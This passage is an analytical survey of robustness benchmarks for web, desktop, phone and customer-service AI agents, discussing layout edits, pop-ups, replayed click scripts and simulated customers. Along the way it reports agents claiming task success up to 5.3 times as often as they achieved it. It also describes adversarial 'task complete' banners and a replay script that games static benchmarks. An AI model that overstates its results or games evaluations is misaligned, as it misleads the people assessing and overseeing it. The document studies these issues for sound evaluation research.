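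People passed every checkpoint in every setting, so the tasks stayed solvable and the graders still accepted correct work. The grader result matters because the checkpoint scripts read the same page structure that one setting disguises. The paper concludes that the edits don't fundamentally make the tasks harder. This holds for the layout edits, where people needed no extra steps, but is less convincing for random failures, where they needed 47% more.

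That extra work matters because each agent had a limit of 100 steps. Actions in the failure setting fail 35% of the time, so an agent that retries needs 1/0.65, or about 1.5, attempts for each success. People took 10.3 steps, close to the 10.8 this predicts. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 66 steps per task on the clean sites, and a task of that length would take about 102 steps with retries, which is over the limit. Part of the drop may therefore come from the limit. A builder who adds random failures should raise the limit in proportion.

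The double-click settings caused the largest losses. In these settings, a single click selects some buttons and links instead of activating them, and the agent has to double-click to activate them. This is normal in a file manager but would be very strange on a shop's checkout button, so the average drop of 27.7 points greatly overstates the losses to expect when companies redesign their sites.

The edit is more useful as a test of whether an agent notices that an action has had no effect. Without a notice explaining the rule, agents repeated an action several times in a row in 96% of runs, compared with 58% on the clean sites, and one agent repeated an action 92 times. Agents also claimed success much more often than they achieved it, up to 5.3 times as often. Adding the notice recovered only about 5 of the 27.7 points lost, so most of the loss doesn't come from having to guess the rule.

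Anyone who copies this edit has to check that the agent can double-click. Two separate click commands are usually too far apart for a browser to count them as one double click. Ishmam and Marino's agents, for example, have no double-click action, so the same edit would make TimeWarp's tasks impossible for them. In a benchmark meant to predict everyday performance, the double-click rule should apply only to file lists and similar elements.

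### Learned skills and renamed elements

Some web agents save procedures from successful runs and reuse them as "skills", such as a short program that filters a list of orders. These agents should be especially sensitive to cosmetic edits, because a saved program may find a button by an `id` that the site later changes.

He and colleagues tested this on WebArena by shuffling, on every page load, the `id`, `class` and `data-*` attributes that don't affect how the site works. Success fell by 4.4 points for SkillWeaver, an earlier agent of this kind (29.1% to 24.7%), by 4.0 points for SkillRL (31.6% to 27.6%), and by 2.1 points for their own system, SCAFFOLD (42.7% to 40.6%). SCAFFOLD's skills describe an element in words, such as "the search input", and a small vision model finds it on the current page. Each skill also checks its result and tries once more if it is wrong.

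Shuffling the attributes probably explains less than half of each drop. He and colleagues reran the unedited tasks a week later, and the three agents lost 2.6, 2.7 and 1.3 points. Nobody had edited the sites, so those losses reflect drift in the sites or variation between runs. Subtracting them leaves 1.8, 1.3 and 0.8 points for the shuffling. Each score is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of up to one point, so effects this small are hard to distinguish from zero. Rerunning the canonical version alongside the variants would give a better baseline than an earlier score.

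SkillShift-Bench puts saved skills through larger changes. Its 355 tasks cover the GitLab, Magento and WordPress pairs described above. Agents learn their skills on the original version of each site, then attempt the tasks on both versions. Each version also has a variant with edited page structure and styling, and another with a single full-screen pop-up that the agent has to close. These are the success rates for ASI, an agent that stores its skills as programs:

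| Site version | No further edit | Edited structure and styling | One pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.7% | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| New version or theme | 41.8% | 33.2% | 15.8% |

The agent's success rate fell by 11.8 points with the upgrade, 4.9 with the page edits on the original sites, and 29.2 with the pop-up. The pop-up also caused the largest drop, and the page edits the smallest, for the other three agents. SkillWeaver came closest to breaking this pattern, losing 17.3 points with the upgrade, about half of its original success rate, and 19.5 with the pop-up.

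Chen and colleagues give an example of how a skill can break. On Magento, two of ASI's skills open the order list and filter it by status. After the structure edit, the status filter appeared to the agent as a table header instead of a selection box, and the command to select an option kept failing until the agent ran out of steps. An edit that changes an element's type is not purely cosmetic for an agent whose commands depend on that type.

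However, broken skills can't explain most of the drop in performance. On the new sites with a pop-up, ASI called a saved skill only 0.05 times per task, so at most 5% of tasks involved one. Failed skills can account for no more than 5 of the 26 points lost with the pop-up there. Most of the runs failed because the agent didn't close the pop-up, whether or not it had a useful skill. Running the same agent without saved skills in all six conditions would separate the effect of failed skills from the agent's general difficulty with altered sites.

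### Why behavioural edits usually cost more

An agent reads each page afresh, so if a button has moved or changed colour, the agent can still find the label "Add to cart" and click it. An agent that reads only the accessibility tree doesn't see some cosmetic edits at all. A behavioural edit stops an action from having its usual result. For example, the agent clicks the right button and nothing happens. It then has to notice the failure, work out the cause and try something else. The repeated clicks in StressWeb show that agents often fail to notice.

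Behavioural edits also tend to affect more of a task. Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, so it completes 82% of such tasks. If an edit lowers the success rate on one step to 90%, the agent completes 75%. If an edit changes how every click works and lowers the rate on all ten steps to 90%, the agent completes 35%. A pop-up is a single obstacle, but it blocks every later step until the agent closes it.

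The distinction isn't absolute. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 13.4 points to StressWeb's distorted layout, slightly more than the 12.7 it lost to pop-ups. The labelled-screenshot agent in TimeWarp lost most of its success on the oldest designs. Rotated or out-of-view text is an obstacle for agents that rely on screenshots. Reports of layout effects should therefore state whether the agent saw HTML, an accessibility tree, a screenshot or a combination.

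How much a change in page behaviour lowers scores also depends on settings the builder chooses. Pop-ups lowered scores by 10.9 points on average in StressWeb, and by 22.3 points in SkillShift-Bench across its four agents and both site versions. StressWeb gives partial credit and allows 100 steps, whereas ASI's failed runs on Magento typically ended after about ten. An agent that wastes six steps on a pop-up can still finish under the longer limit but probably not under the shorter one. Running some variants with twice the step limit would show how many failures are only delays.

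## Varying desktop and phone environments

Most desktop and phone benchmarks restore a saved snapshot before every run. In OSWorld, for example, every attempt at a task begins with the same files, open windows and button positions. This makes runs comparable, but it also means a sequence of clicks that worked once will probably work again, even if the agent never looks at the screen.

### Replaying recorded clicks

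D'Oro and colleagues built such an agent from recordings of a frontier model's successful run on each task. A script of about 1 MB repeated the recorded clicks, taps and keystrokes in order without observing the screen. The recordings came from Claude Opus 4.6 for OSWorld and for DigiWorld, their own phone benchmark, and from Gemini 3 Pro for MobileWorld, another phone benchmark.

| Benchmark | Starting conditions | Model's success | Script's success |
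|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Fixed | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld, 96 of its 201 tasks | Fixed | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Data, theme and starting screen vary | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script matched its source on OSWorld and beat it by 8.8 points on MobileWorld. On DigiWorld, it succeeded only at simple navigation, such as opening the contacts list or logging out, where the button stays in the same place in every configuration.

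DigiWorld also has different apps and tasks from the other two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variation. Running the script on DigiWorld with all variation switched off would isolate it. Still, variation is by far the most likely explanation, because a script that gets no input from the screen can't adjust when a contact moves down the list.

A builder can use the same script to test a new suite. If a recording from the source task still passes on a variant, the edit hasn't changed the actions the task requires. A low replay score is only a minimum requirement, because even moving a window by 100 pixels can make the recorded clicks miss. A model that has learned which menu items to choose could still repeat the same steps.

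### Why the script can beat its source

D'Oro and colleagues prove that the script's expected score equals the source agent's pass@k, which is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If an agent completes a task with probability p, all k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of having a success to record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When the environment always starts and responds in the same way, a recorded success works every time, so this is also the script's chance of completing the task. Averaging over tasks gives pass@k.

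Suppose the agent succeeds half the time and gets three attempts. The chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, so the script's expected success rate is 87.5%. If the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, the script still has a 90% chance of success after 45 attempts. As the number of attempts grows, the script's expected score approaches 100% on any static benchmark where the agent has some chance of completing each task.

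How much the script gains depends on how the agent's successes are spread across tasks. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the others also averages 50%, but its script scores 50% no matter how many attempts are recorded. The tiny gain on OSWorld could therefore mean that Claude was consistent or that the recordings came from few attempts. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts.

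The proof assumes that every run starts from the same state, that the environment responds identically to the same actions, and that the attempts are independent. Real software meets these conditions only approximately. A window that loads slowly can make a recorded click land in the wrong place, and some MobileWorld tasks use the live internet. Someone also has to identify which attempts succeeded, and an agent working for a user usually has no grader to do this.

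The experiment shows that a static test permits a script to replay copied actions. It doesn't show that Claude or Gemini replays memorized answers, since both models had to find the actions that the script copied. Training on OSWorld solutions could help a model, but the experiment doesn't test for that.

One reason to avoid pass@k as a headline score for computer use is that an agent changes the machine as it goes. If it sends the wrong email, the user can't discard that attempt and pick a better one. The measure comes from code generation, where a developer can generate several programs, test them separately and keep one that works.

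### DigiWorld's 3.2 million configurations

DigiWorld has 15 hand-built Android apps, including email, banking, shopping and smart-home apps. Each app keeps its content in a database, its current screen in a separate file, and its colours and fonts in a theme, so a program can change any of these independently. The benchmark has 387 task templates, called scenarios, and filling in their blanks gives more than 4,300 tasks.

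Each app has about ten data profiles, ten themes and ten starting states, so one task can appear in up to about 1,000 forms. Across all tasks, that would give roughly 4.3 million configurations, of which more than 3.2 million remain after automatic checks. Before a run, a program loads the chosen database and starting state onto an emulated phone. The agent sees screenshots and can tap, type and scroll. After the run, database queries compare the final state with the initial one or compute the correct answer to a question.

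The checks run before any agent runs. In a hypothetical example, the task is to send $50 to Alice in the payment app, and each data profile has a different wallet and payment history.

1. **Coherence.** Some tasks need extra records, which have to fit the profile. Their templates contain placeholders such as `{{current_user_email}}`, and the program fills these from that profile's database. It can also date a new transaction midway through the existing history.
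2. **Feasibility.** The program checks four kinds of condition: a record exists, there are enough records of some type, a balance is large enough, or a list with limited space isn't full. A profile with $30 in the wallet fails.
3. **Triviality.** The grader runs on the untouched starting state. If it already passes, perhaps because the history contains a matching payment to Alice, the program excludes the profile.

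These checks cover only the data. As in the shopping example, a theme can still hide a button, so the 3.2 million configurations may not all be solvable. The paper describes the triviality check as running once per data profile. A task such as opening the contacts list may already be complete if the app starts on that screen, so a builder who varies the starting screen should repeat the check for each starting screen.

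An evaluation doesn't have to cover every configuration. D'Oro and colleagues estimate that it requires 20 runs per scenario, or 7,740 per model, which take a few hours on parallel machines.

To measure the effect of each kind of variation, the researchers compared configurations that differed in only one respect. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate differed on average by 18.6 points when the task's values changed, 17.1 when the data profile changed, 16.1 when the theme changed and 14.4 when the starting state changed. These are averages of absolute differences, so chance alone would make them positive. For their simulations, the researchers estimate that true success rates within a scenario have a standard deviation of only about 5 points between configurations. Much of each figure is therefore probably noise, and the order of the four is weak evidence of which kind of variation matters most.

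### OpenApps and the fall from 63% to 4%

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides six much simpler apps: a to-do list, a calendar, a messenger, a map, a shop and a code editor. A text file sets each app's colours, fonts and content. The grader compares the apps' full final state with the target state, so an agent that adds "buy milk" to the list but also deletes an appointment fails.

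The 15 tasks take only a few steps each. Seven agents attempted them in eight versions of the apps, for more than 10,000 runs in all. Besides the default, three versions change the appearance (black and white, a dark theme, and a hard-to-read script font) and four change the content (German text, long descriptions, misleading descriptions, and adversarial text such as a banner stating that the task is complete).

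In the best-known result, the average success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 4% to 63% across versions. Those figures exclude tasks the model didn't solve in any version. Over all 15 tasks, the range is 2% to 29%, which implies that the published figures cover about seven tasks. The table gives success rates over all tasks for five of the agents.

| Agent | Default | Lowest version | Highest version |
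|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 78%, default | 84%, script font |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 69%, dark theme | 82%, German |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 5%, dark theme | 43%, script font |
| Kimi-VL | 21% | 2%, German or adversarial text | 29%, black and white |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 2%, German | 23%, misleading text |

The gap between the best and worst of eight versions is also not the same measure as a drop from the default score. The large effects came from small models. Kimi-VL's largest drop from the default was 19 points, while Claude lost at most 6 and GPT-4o did at least as well in every changed version as in the default.

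With so few tasks, a single task can change the average a lot. Qwen's score rose by 15 points with misleading text, and about 6 of those points came from one task, opening a named page, where its success rate rose from 6% to 100%.

The effect of a dark theme on UI-TARS, a model trained to operate interfaces from screenshots alone, depends on screen resolution. In a separate comparison, switching from the default theme to the dark theme lowered its success rate from 69% to 6% at 1920 × 1080 pixels, but only from 63% to 61% at 1280 × 720. Builders who test only at the higher resolution could wrongly conclude that the agent can't handle dark themes at all, so they should treat resolution as part of the test condition and publish it.

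An agent can also look stable because it fails most tasks in every condition, so an unchanged score is good evidence of robustness only if the agent succeeds often enough for a drop to show. In a further test with easier tasks, GPT-4o received only screenshots, without the accessibility tree it had in the main runs. It scored 11% in five of six conditions and 0% in the other. With the tree, it scored 100% in all six.

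### AgentHijack's nine corruptions of OSWorld

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, kept OSWorld's real applications and added disturbances to them. They applied nine corruptions to all 369 tasks, giving 3,321 altered tasks. A configuration file controls details such as a pop-up's text or the step at which an accidental click happens. The agents saw only screenshots. These are the success rates for four of the nine models:

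| Condition | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B-DPO | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.2% | 22.4% | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| Pop-ups | 10.3% | 15.5% | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| Changed resolution | 11.7% | 14.3% | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| Marks on the screen | 23.3% | 20.4% | 9.5% | 6.6% |
| Subtitles | 22.8% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Overlapping windows | 19.3% | 18.9% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| Accidental click | 22.5% | 14.4% | 7.5% | 4.6% |
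| Minimised application | 20.8% | 15.2% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| No network connection | 22.0% | 19.8% | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| Login check | 10.5% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Average of the nine corruptions | 18.1% | 16.4% | 7.1% | 5.6% |

The averages in the last row are slightly lower than the published ones, which include the clean score. The corresponding drops are 6.1, 6.0, 3.9 and 2.5 points. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, pop-ups, changed resolution and login checks account for almost three-quarters of the total loss, while marks and subtitles make little difference.

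In a case study of that model, Sun and colleagues describe three kinds of error. Visual clutter made the model click in slightly the wrong place, or click a pop-up that wasn't covering its target. After an accidental click opened a menu, the model focused on the menu or treated it as the result of its own last action. When the network was down, the model kept trying instead of reporting the fault.

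Some of the nine corruptions produce unfair variants. The login check can require a password that the agent doesn't have, which makes the task impossible. A missing network connection makes a web task impossible but hardly matters when the agent is editing a local spreadsheet. A builder should apply such faults only where the agent can recover, or else count reporting the problem as the correct outcome.

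Sun and colleagues also built an improved agent, which scored 27.8% on clean tasks and averaged 22.3% across the corruptions. A second model, the "onlooker", inspects the starting state and can request a fresh setup. The option to start afresh probably explains much of the agent's 20.2% score with login checks, but it avoids the obstacle instead of dealing with it. They also trained the agent on 128 tasks sampled from the same benchmark, so familiarity with the tasks may account for some of the improvement.

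The main weakness is that the tested models did poorly on OSWorld even without the corruptions. Four of the nine solved less than 6% of the clean tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 4.2%, or about 16 tasks, and lost 2.0 points on average with the corruptions. Its successor Claude Opus 4.6 reached 70.6% in the replay study. The step limit, which the paper gives as 15 in one place and 10 in another, may also have turned some delays into failures. The corruptions are worth reusing, but current agents need to be tested on them with a longer step limit.

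### RealGUINoise and the design of the agent

In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and asked whether some agent designs withstand disturbances better than others. Their benchmark has 172 tasks on saved copies of real web pages and 35 on five open-source Android apps. The researchers used scripts to add disturbances to the web pages and rebuilt the phone apps with disturbances in the code. The 42 types of disturbance include delayed content, incoming calls, fake search bars and tiny close buttons.

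Six of the seven agents ran on GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Claude Computer Use, ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent attempted every compatible task three times in clean and noisy conditions, with at most ten steps per run. The scores are pass@3, so a task counts as solved if any of the three runs succeeds.

| Agent | Environment | How it selects a target | Clean | Noisy | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
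| Self-Operating Computer | Web | Screen coordinates | 85.6% | 71.4% | 16.6% |
| WebVoyager | Web | Page elements | 31.3% | 17.9% | 42.9% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Phone | Screen coordinates | 40.0% | 25.7% | 35.8% |
| AppAgent | Phone | Interface elements | 40.0% | 8.6% | 78.6% |

OpenManus, which works through tool calls, had the smallest relative loss, at 13.8%. Under visual disturbances, agents that click at coordinates generally lost less than several that choose from a list of elements. This may be because an overlay or fake button also adds entries to the list. However, receiving structured information about the page did not consistently help or hurt.

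Wu and colleagues rightly treat this pattern as exploratory. Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent use the same model and have the same clean score, but they also differ in how they plan, remember and check their actions. The phone result is based on 35 tasks, of which Mobile-Agent-E went from solving 14 to 9 and AppAgent from 14 to 3. Running one scaffold with and without its element list would test the design better.

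Disturbances to timing caused the largest relative loss, 35.3%, followed by misleading or contradictory content (26.7%), altered responses to actions (23.1%) and visual changes (16.0%). This agrees with the pattern in web benchmarks, where changes to behaviour usually cause larger losses than changes to layout. Individual types of disturbance have too few tasks to rank. Incoming calls, for example, caused a 100% loss, but the 35 phone tasks are split among seven types, or about five tasks each.

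Pass@3 also distorts the size of a drop. If an agent's chance of success on one run falls from 80% to 60%, its pass@3 falls by only 5.6 points, from 99.2% to 93.6%. A smaller drop, from 20% to 10%, lowers pass@3 by 21.7 points, from 48.8% to 27.1%. Wu and colleagues have three runs of every task, so they could avoid this problem by reporting the average success rate of a single run.

GPT-5.5 graded the runs, including those of the six agents built on it. It agreed with human graders on 94.4% of success judgements in a pilot study, though the reported percentages are consistent with a sample of only 36 runs. It also found more unsafe actions under noise. The share of AppAgent's runs with no unsafe actions fell from 100% to 54.3%.

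Even when an agent succeeded in both conditions, it took different steps. Turning the clean sequence of steps into the noisy one took an average of 0.81 edits per clean step. Some of that difference is ordinary variation, because an agent may also take different steps on a second clean run. Comparing clean runs with one another would show how much the noise added.

### Adapting a benchmark or rebuilding the apps

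Of these four benchmarks, only AgentHijack makes variants of an established one. DigiWorld and OpenApps consist of new apps with new tasks, while RealGUINoise sets new tasks in copies of existing pages and apps.

Adapting an established benchmark keeps each variant tied to a published task. Each AgentHijack task has an OSWorld original with the same goal and grading script, in software that people use. However, the builder has limited control. A builder can show a pop-up over any task, but changing the values in a request often requires new reference files, as with the automatic OSWorld variants described earlier.

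Rebuilding the apps gives the builder control over every record, colour and starting screen, and lets the grader read the full state. It can also reduce the computing resources each run needs. An OpenApps instance needs less than 10 MB of memory and one ordinary processor, whereas a full clone of a website can take more than 100 GB. But rebuilt apps lose some realism. D'Oro and colleagues rate the OpenApps programs as only partly realistic because they lack the depth of real products. DigiWorld's apps are fuller, but its builders had to make all 15 by hand.

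A rebuilt suite also has no published baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.6% on OSWorld and 45.7% on DigiWorld, but the 24.9-point difference can't be attributed to variation alone, because the tasks, apps and type of device also changed. The builder needs a fixed version of the new suite for comparison. In OpenApps, the default settings can serve as that version. In DigiWorld, turning off all variation makes the suite behave identically from run to run.

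Editing only what the agent receives takes even less work. In *OS-SPEAR*, Wu, Hua and colleagues (2026) apply ten disturbances to the screenshots and text in tasks drawn from existing benchmarks. They used their toolkit to evaluate 22 agents. Adding visual noise to a screenshot can test perception, but it doesn't move any buttons, so a replayed script would be unaffected.

The best first step for a builder starting from OSWorld is probably to vary the setup file. It can open the same document in a window of a different size, add unrelated files to the folder, or start with another application in front. The goal and any reference file can stay the same. The builder then has to confirm that the grader still finds the right file or window, that the task isn't already complete, and that a person can finish it. Replaying old recordings on the new versions shows whether the changes are large enough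 to make a fixed list of clicks fail.

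## Varying policies, records and simulated users in customer-service benchmarks

In τ-bench and τ²-Bench, the correct outcome of a task depends on the policy the agent must follow, the records in the database and the customer's request. A builder can vary any of these, but an edit to one may make the stored answer wrong or contradict the other two. The language model that simulates the customer can also leave out or misstate something the task needs.

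### One refund under two rules

Suppose a shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and a customer wants a refund for a kettle delivered 20 days ago. The agent should identify her, check the date, get her consent and call the refund tool. The correct final database shows a refund on that order. If the builder changes the limit to 14 days, the agent should refuse, and the correct final database is the same as the starting one.

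After changing the refund limit in the policy document, the builder has to delete the refund call from the stored solution, replay the remaining actions and save the new final database. If the grader expects the agent to state the refund amount, the builder has to remove that requirement too. The old limit may also be in the refund tool's code. If the tool still accepts refunds up to 30 days, the agent has to apply the new limit itself, as the test requires. But if the builder had raised the limit to 45 days, the same tool would block some correct refunds. The environment needs a fixed current date as well. Otherwise, the kettle's age will rise from 20 days to 27 if the test is run a week later.

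The simulated customer's instruction may not cover what she does after a refusal, since the original conversation ended in a refund. If the simulator improvises and asks for an exchange that the policy permits, a good agent will make the exchange and then fail the check that the database is unchanged. The instruction should either have her accept the refusal or name the alternative she wants, in which case the correct final database includes that alternative.

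As with other refusal tasks, an agent that does nothing would pass. One remedy is to give the customer a second request in both versions of the task, such as changing the address on another order. τ²-Bench can also check the conversation itself, for example whether the agent explained why it refused.

A good set of variants includes orders whose outcome doesn't change:

| Kettle delivered | 30-day limit | 14-day limit |
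|---|---|---|
| 10 days ago | Refund | Refund |
| 20 days ago | Refund | Refusal |
| 40 days ago | Refusal | Refusal |

With 20 orders of each age, an agent that still applies the 30-day limit gets 40 of the 60 right under the new rule, and so does an agent that refuses every request. Reporting scores separately for each age distinguishes the two, because the first agent fails the 20-day orders and the second fails the 10-day ones.

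Editing the record can produce the same refusal without changing the policy. If the delivery date is changed from 20 to 40 days ago, the 30-day rule forbids the refund. A user variant might instead have the customer insist that the kettle arrived last week. The correct outcome stays the same if the policy requires the agent to rely on the record.

### Removing or rewriting the policy

Yao and colleagues removed the policy document from the agent's prompt in the original τ-bench. GPT-4o's score fell only slightly in the retail domain, where many rules agree with common sense, and much more in the airline domain, where the rules are harder to guess. The correct outcomes stayed the same, so the drop in score measures how much the agent needs the document. A small drop may mean that the agent guessed the rules well, or that it made little use of them even when it had the document.

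Barres and colleagues compared two formats of the τ²-Bench telecom policy, one of which gives a more specific workflow for each type of problem. The tasks and their correct outcomes were the same in both. The more specific format slightly improved the success rates of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in ordinary conversations. When the agents also received the list of correct tool calls, it lowered both models' scores, perhaps because the extra directions confused them. A builder who changes a rule should therefore keep the rest of the policy's wording and format the same.

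Neither experiment replaces one rule with another, so neither shows whether an agent will follow a changed rule or fall back on a familiar one. A test of this would need to run the same customers and orders several times under each refund limit.

A new domain is a poor substitute for a changed policy because it also changes the records, tools and tasks. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks, but those gaps can't be attributed to the policies. Tests generated from a set of rules have the same problem. For example, Barres and colleagues describe IntellAgent, which builds new conversations from a graph of a domain's policies. Its scores correlate strongly with τ-bench's, but its tasks have no originals to compare them with.

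### Composing telecom tasks from small faults

The telecom domain shows how a program can keep a record edit, its solution and its grader consistent. Barres and colleagues define each small fault with three sets of functions. For airplane mode, they are:

- **Initialization:** `set_airplane_mode(True)` creates the fault on the customer's simulated phone.
- **Solution:** `toggle_airplane_mode()` repairs it, using a tool that the customer has.
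- **Assertion:** `assert_service_status("connected")` checks that the phone has service at the end.

The faults form 15 groups, and faults in the same group are alternatives or can't occur together. The generator picks at most one fault from each group and combines the chosen faults' functions into one task. It then runs the initialization and the solution and confirms that every assertion holds. It also checks that the task isn't solved before the last repair, which excludes faults that another repair would fix by accident.

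This process produced 2,285 tasks. Barres and colleagues selected 114 of them, each with two to nine faults, to balance the types of complaint and the number of faults. The same method would suit the refund example. One function would set the delivery date, another would derive the correct action from the date and the limit, and a third would check the order.

In telecom, success depends only on the assertions, which are more lenient than the graders in the other domains. The retail grader, for example, compares the whole database with the correct one. A telecom agent that restores the connection but also makes an unwanted change to the customer's plan could pass unless an assertion covers the plan. A builder who copies this method should also check that unrelated records haven't changed.

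### How simulated customers differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in the 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent and the grader stayed the same. The models were too cooperative and too uniform in style. They gave complete information early, rarely seemed unsure, and tended to change course without objecting when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back.

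Zhou and colleagues devised the User-Sim Index to summarise the differences. It averages six scores and runs from 0 to 100. Four scores cover communication style, disclosure of information, requests for clarification and reactions to errors. The fifth compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, and the sixth compares the two groups' ratings of the agent. For each measure of behaviour, the similarity is twice the smaller of the human and simulated values, divided by their sum and multiplied by 100. If people averaged 10 words per message and a simulator averaged 30, the similarity would be 2 × 10 / 40 × 100 = 50.

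People scored 92.7 when compared with other people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and GPT-4o scored 71.2. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Neither were the four models trained to simulate users or human behaviour, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than they do with people. The size of the effect depends on the simulator. They group tasks by difficulty and average the gap in success rates between simulated and human customers. The gap was 9.6 points when GPT-4o played the customer and 17.2 when GPT-5.1 did, compared with 8.1 between different groups of people. Although GPT-4o wrote very unlike a person, its gap was only slightly larger than the one between groups of people.

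*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) first changed only the model that plays the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent, success on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using different simulators for the original benchmark and its variants could therefore lower the success rate by nearly nine points even if the tasks were identical.

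They then had people from four countries attempt 18 of the retail tasks. They chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, in five earlier runs with a simulated customer, so the average simulated success rate was 50%. With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, but the differences were larger for some groups of tasks. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with a simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on those it had solved in three of five simulated runs.

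Seshadri and colleagues take this to mean that simulators underestimate agents on the hardest tasks and overestimate them on moderate ones. Part of the apparent underestimate is probably due to luck in the runs used to choose the tasks, as with the source tasks that Pu and colleagues selected. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time still has a 17% chance of failing it five times in a row.

The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A single simulated customer can't represent both groups, even if it is realistic on average.

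The participants in both studies were also acting out written instructions. A person who forgets one of the customer's requests can cause the database check to fail, just as a simulator can. Participants' mistakes may therefore explain some of the lower success with people.

### Persona Policies

In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated customers behave more like people. Their method, Persona Policies, adds behaviour instructions to the simulator's prompt and leaves each task's customer goal, database and grader unchanged. They also instruct the simulator in the prompt that the persona affects how the customer communicates but not the customer's goal.

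A Python program writes these instructions in two stages. It first asks a language model for descriptions of varied customers, such as a commuter typing with one hand or a meticulous clerk, and marks which behaviours each customer has. It then expands each description into a page of directions for the particular task. The starting program uses four customer behaviours: terse, skeptical, frustrated and ambiguous.

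Chopra and colleagues improve the program by evolution. In each round, a language model edits the code, and the new version generates customers who talk to a fixed agent. The score combines two quantities:

- **Human-likeness** is the probability, according to a trained classifier, that a real person wrote the customer's messages. The classifier uses 19 features, including message length, politeness and how often the customer objects.
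- **Coverage** measures how well a group of generated customers spreads over the range of behaviour in real conversations. It falls if all of them resemble one type of person, or if they behave unlike anyone in the data.

The human data for τ²-Bench are the conversations Zhou and colleagues collected. After up to 70 rounds, one of the evolved programs had replaced the general traits with specific habits, such as sending three short messages in a row or answering only the agent's last question.

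The new simulated customers are much more lifelike. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the simulator in the retail domain, the average human-likeness score rose from 0.11 to 0.66, compared with 0.96 for people. Average message length fell from 54.6 words to 11.4, close to the human figure of 9.2. Sixteen human judges labelled the new customer as a person 80.4% of the time, up from 46.5% for the default simulator.

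These results describe the customers but don't show how far an agent's score falls with them. The success rates that Chopra and colleagues report compare two trained agents, one trained on conversations with default customers and the other on a mixture of default and persona customers. In live chats with people, the agent trained on the mixture succeeded 36.4% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the other. The published improvement of 23% is relative, and the absolute difference is 6.9 percentage points. With about 120 chats per agent, chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

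The method has a more serious weakness as a source of perturbed variants: it can make a task unsolvable. In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a fleece jacket for a red one with a half zipper. One generated persona, which had a human-likeness of 0.975, has the simulator give only the colour, "forget" the zipper and misspell the customer's email address. Another also has it forget a second request. If the customer never mentions the zipper, the agent can do everything right and still order the wrong jacket. The specific instruction to forget part of the goal conflicts with the general instruction to preserve it, and the score used in the evolution has no term for whether the task is still solvable.

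### TIPER

TIPER looks for customers who make a particular agent fail, and adds checks meant to keep the task intact. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, divide a benchmark's tasks into three sets, for searching, choosing and final testing. The search usually runs for 15 rounds:

1. A language model, GPT-5.5, reads conversations in which the agent succeeded or failed and rewrites part of the current persona.
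2. A smaller model rejects personas that are incoherent, refer to a particular task, or tell the customer to invent facts or refuse direct questions. A similarity check removes near-copies.
3. The new persona must lower the agent's score on a small batch of tasks.
4. It then faces the second set of tasks. Two judge models examine the failed runs, and the persona is rejected if the customer broke the task in more than 5% of them.
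5. The search keeps up to three personas, favouring those that cause failures on different tasks.

The persona with the lowest score on the second set goes to the final test, which uses three new runs of each task. The judges examine these runs too, and Xie and colleagues exclude any in which either judge finds a serious error by the customer. They estimate that the twelve main searches and tests cost between $1,500 and $2,500 in model calls.

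The table shows success rates for GPT-5.4. The first four domains come from τ³-bench, a later release that adds banking, and the delivery domain comes from VitaBench, another benchmark with simulated customers.

| Domain | Default customer | TIPER customer | Drop in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 81.5% | 56.2% | 25.3 | 12.3 to 38.9 |
| Banking | 33.3% | 27.5% | 5.8 | −8.2 to 19.9 |
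| Retail | 78.4% | 71.6% | 6.8 | −5.6 to 19.8 |
| Airline | 86.7% | 76.7% | 10.0 | −7.2 to 27.8 |
| Delivery | 66.7% | 41.7% | 25.0 | 15.0 to 35.0 |

Scores fell in all 12 domains that Xie and colleagues tested with GPT-5.4, by a median of 16.1 points, but the intervals for banking, retail and airline include zero. The telecom result is much stronger, because they repeated the search there for six other agents and found drops of 13.0 to 39.5 points, with every interval above zero. Even GLM-5.2, which solved 95.1% of the telecom tasks with the default customer, fell to 69.8%.

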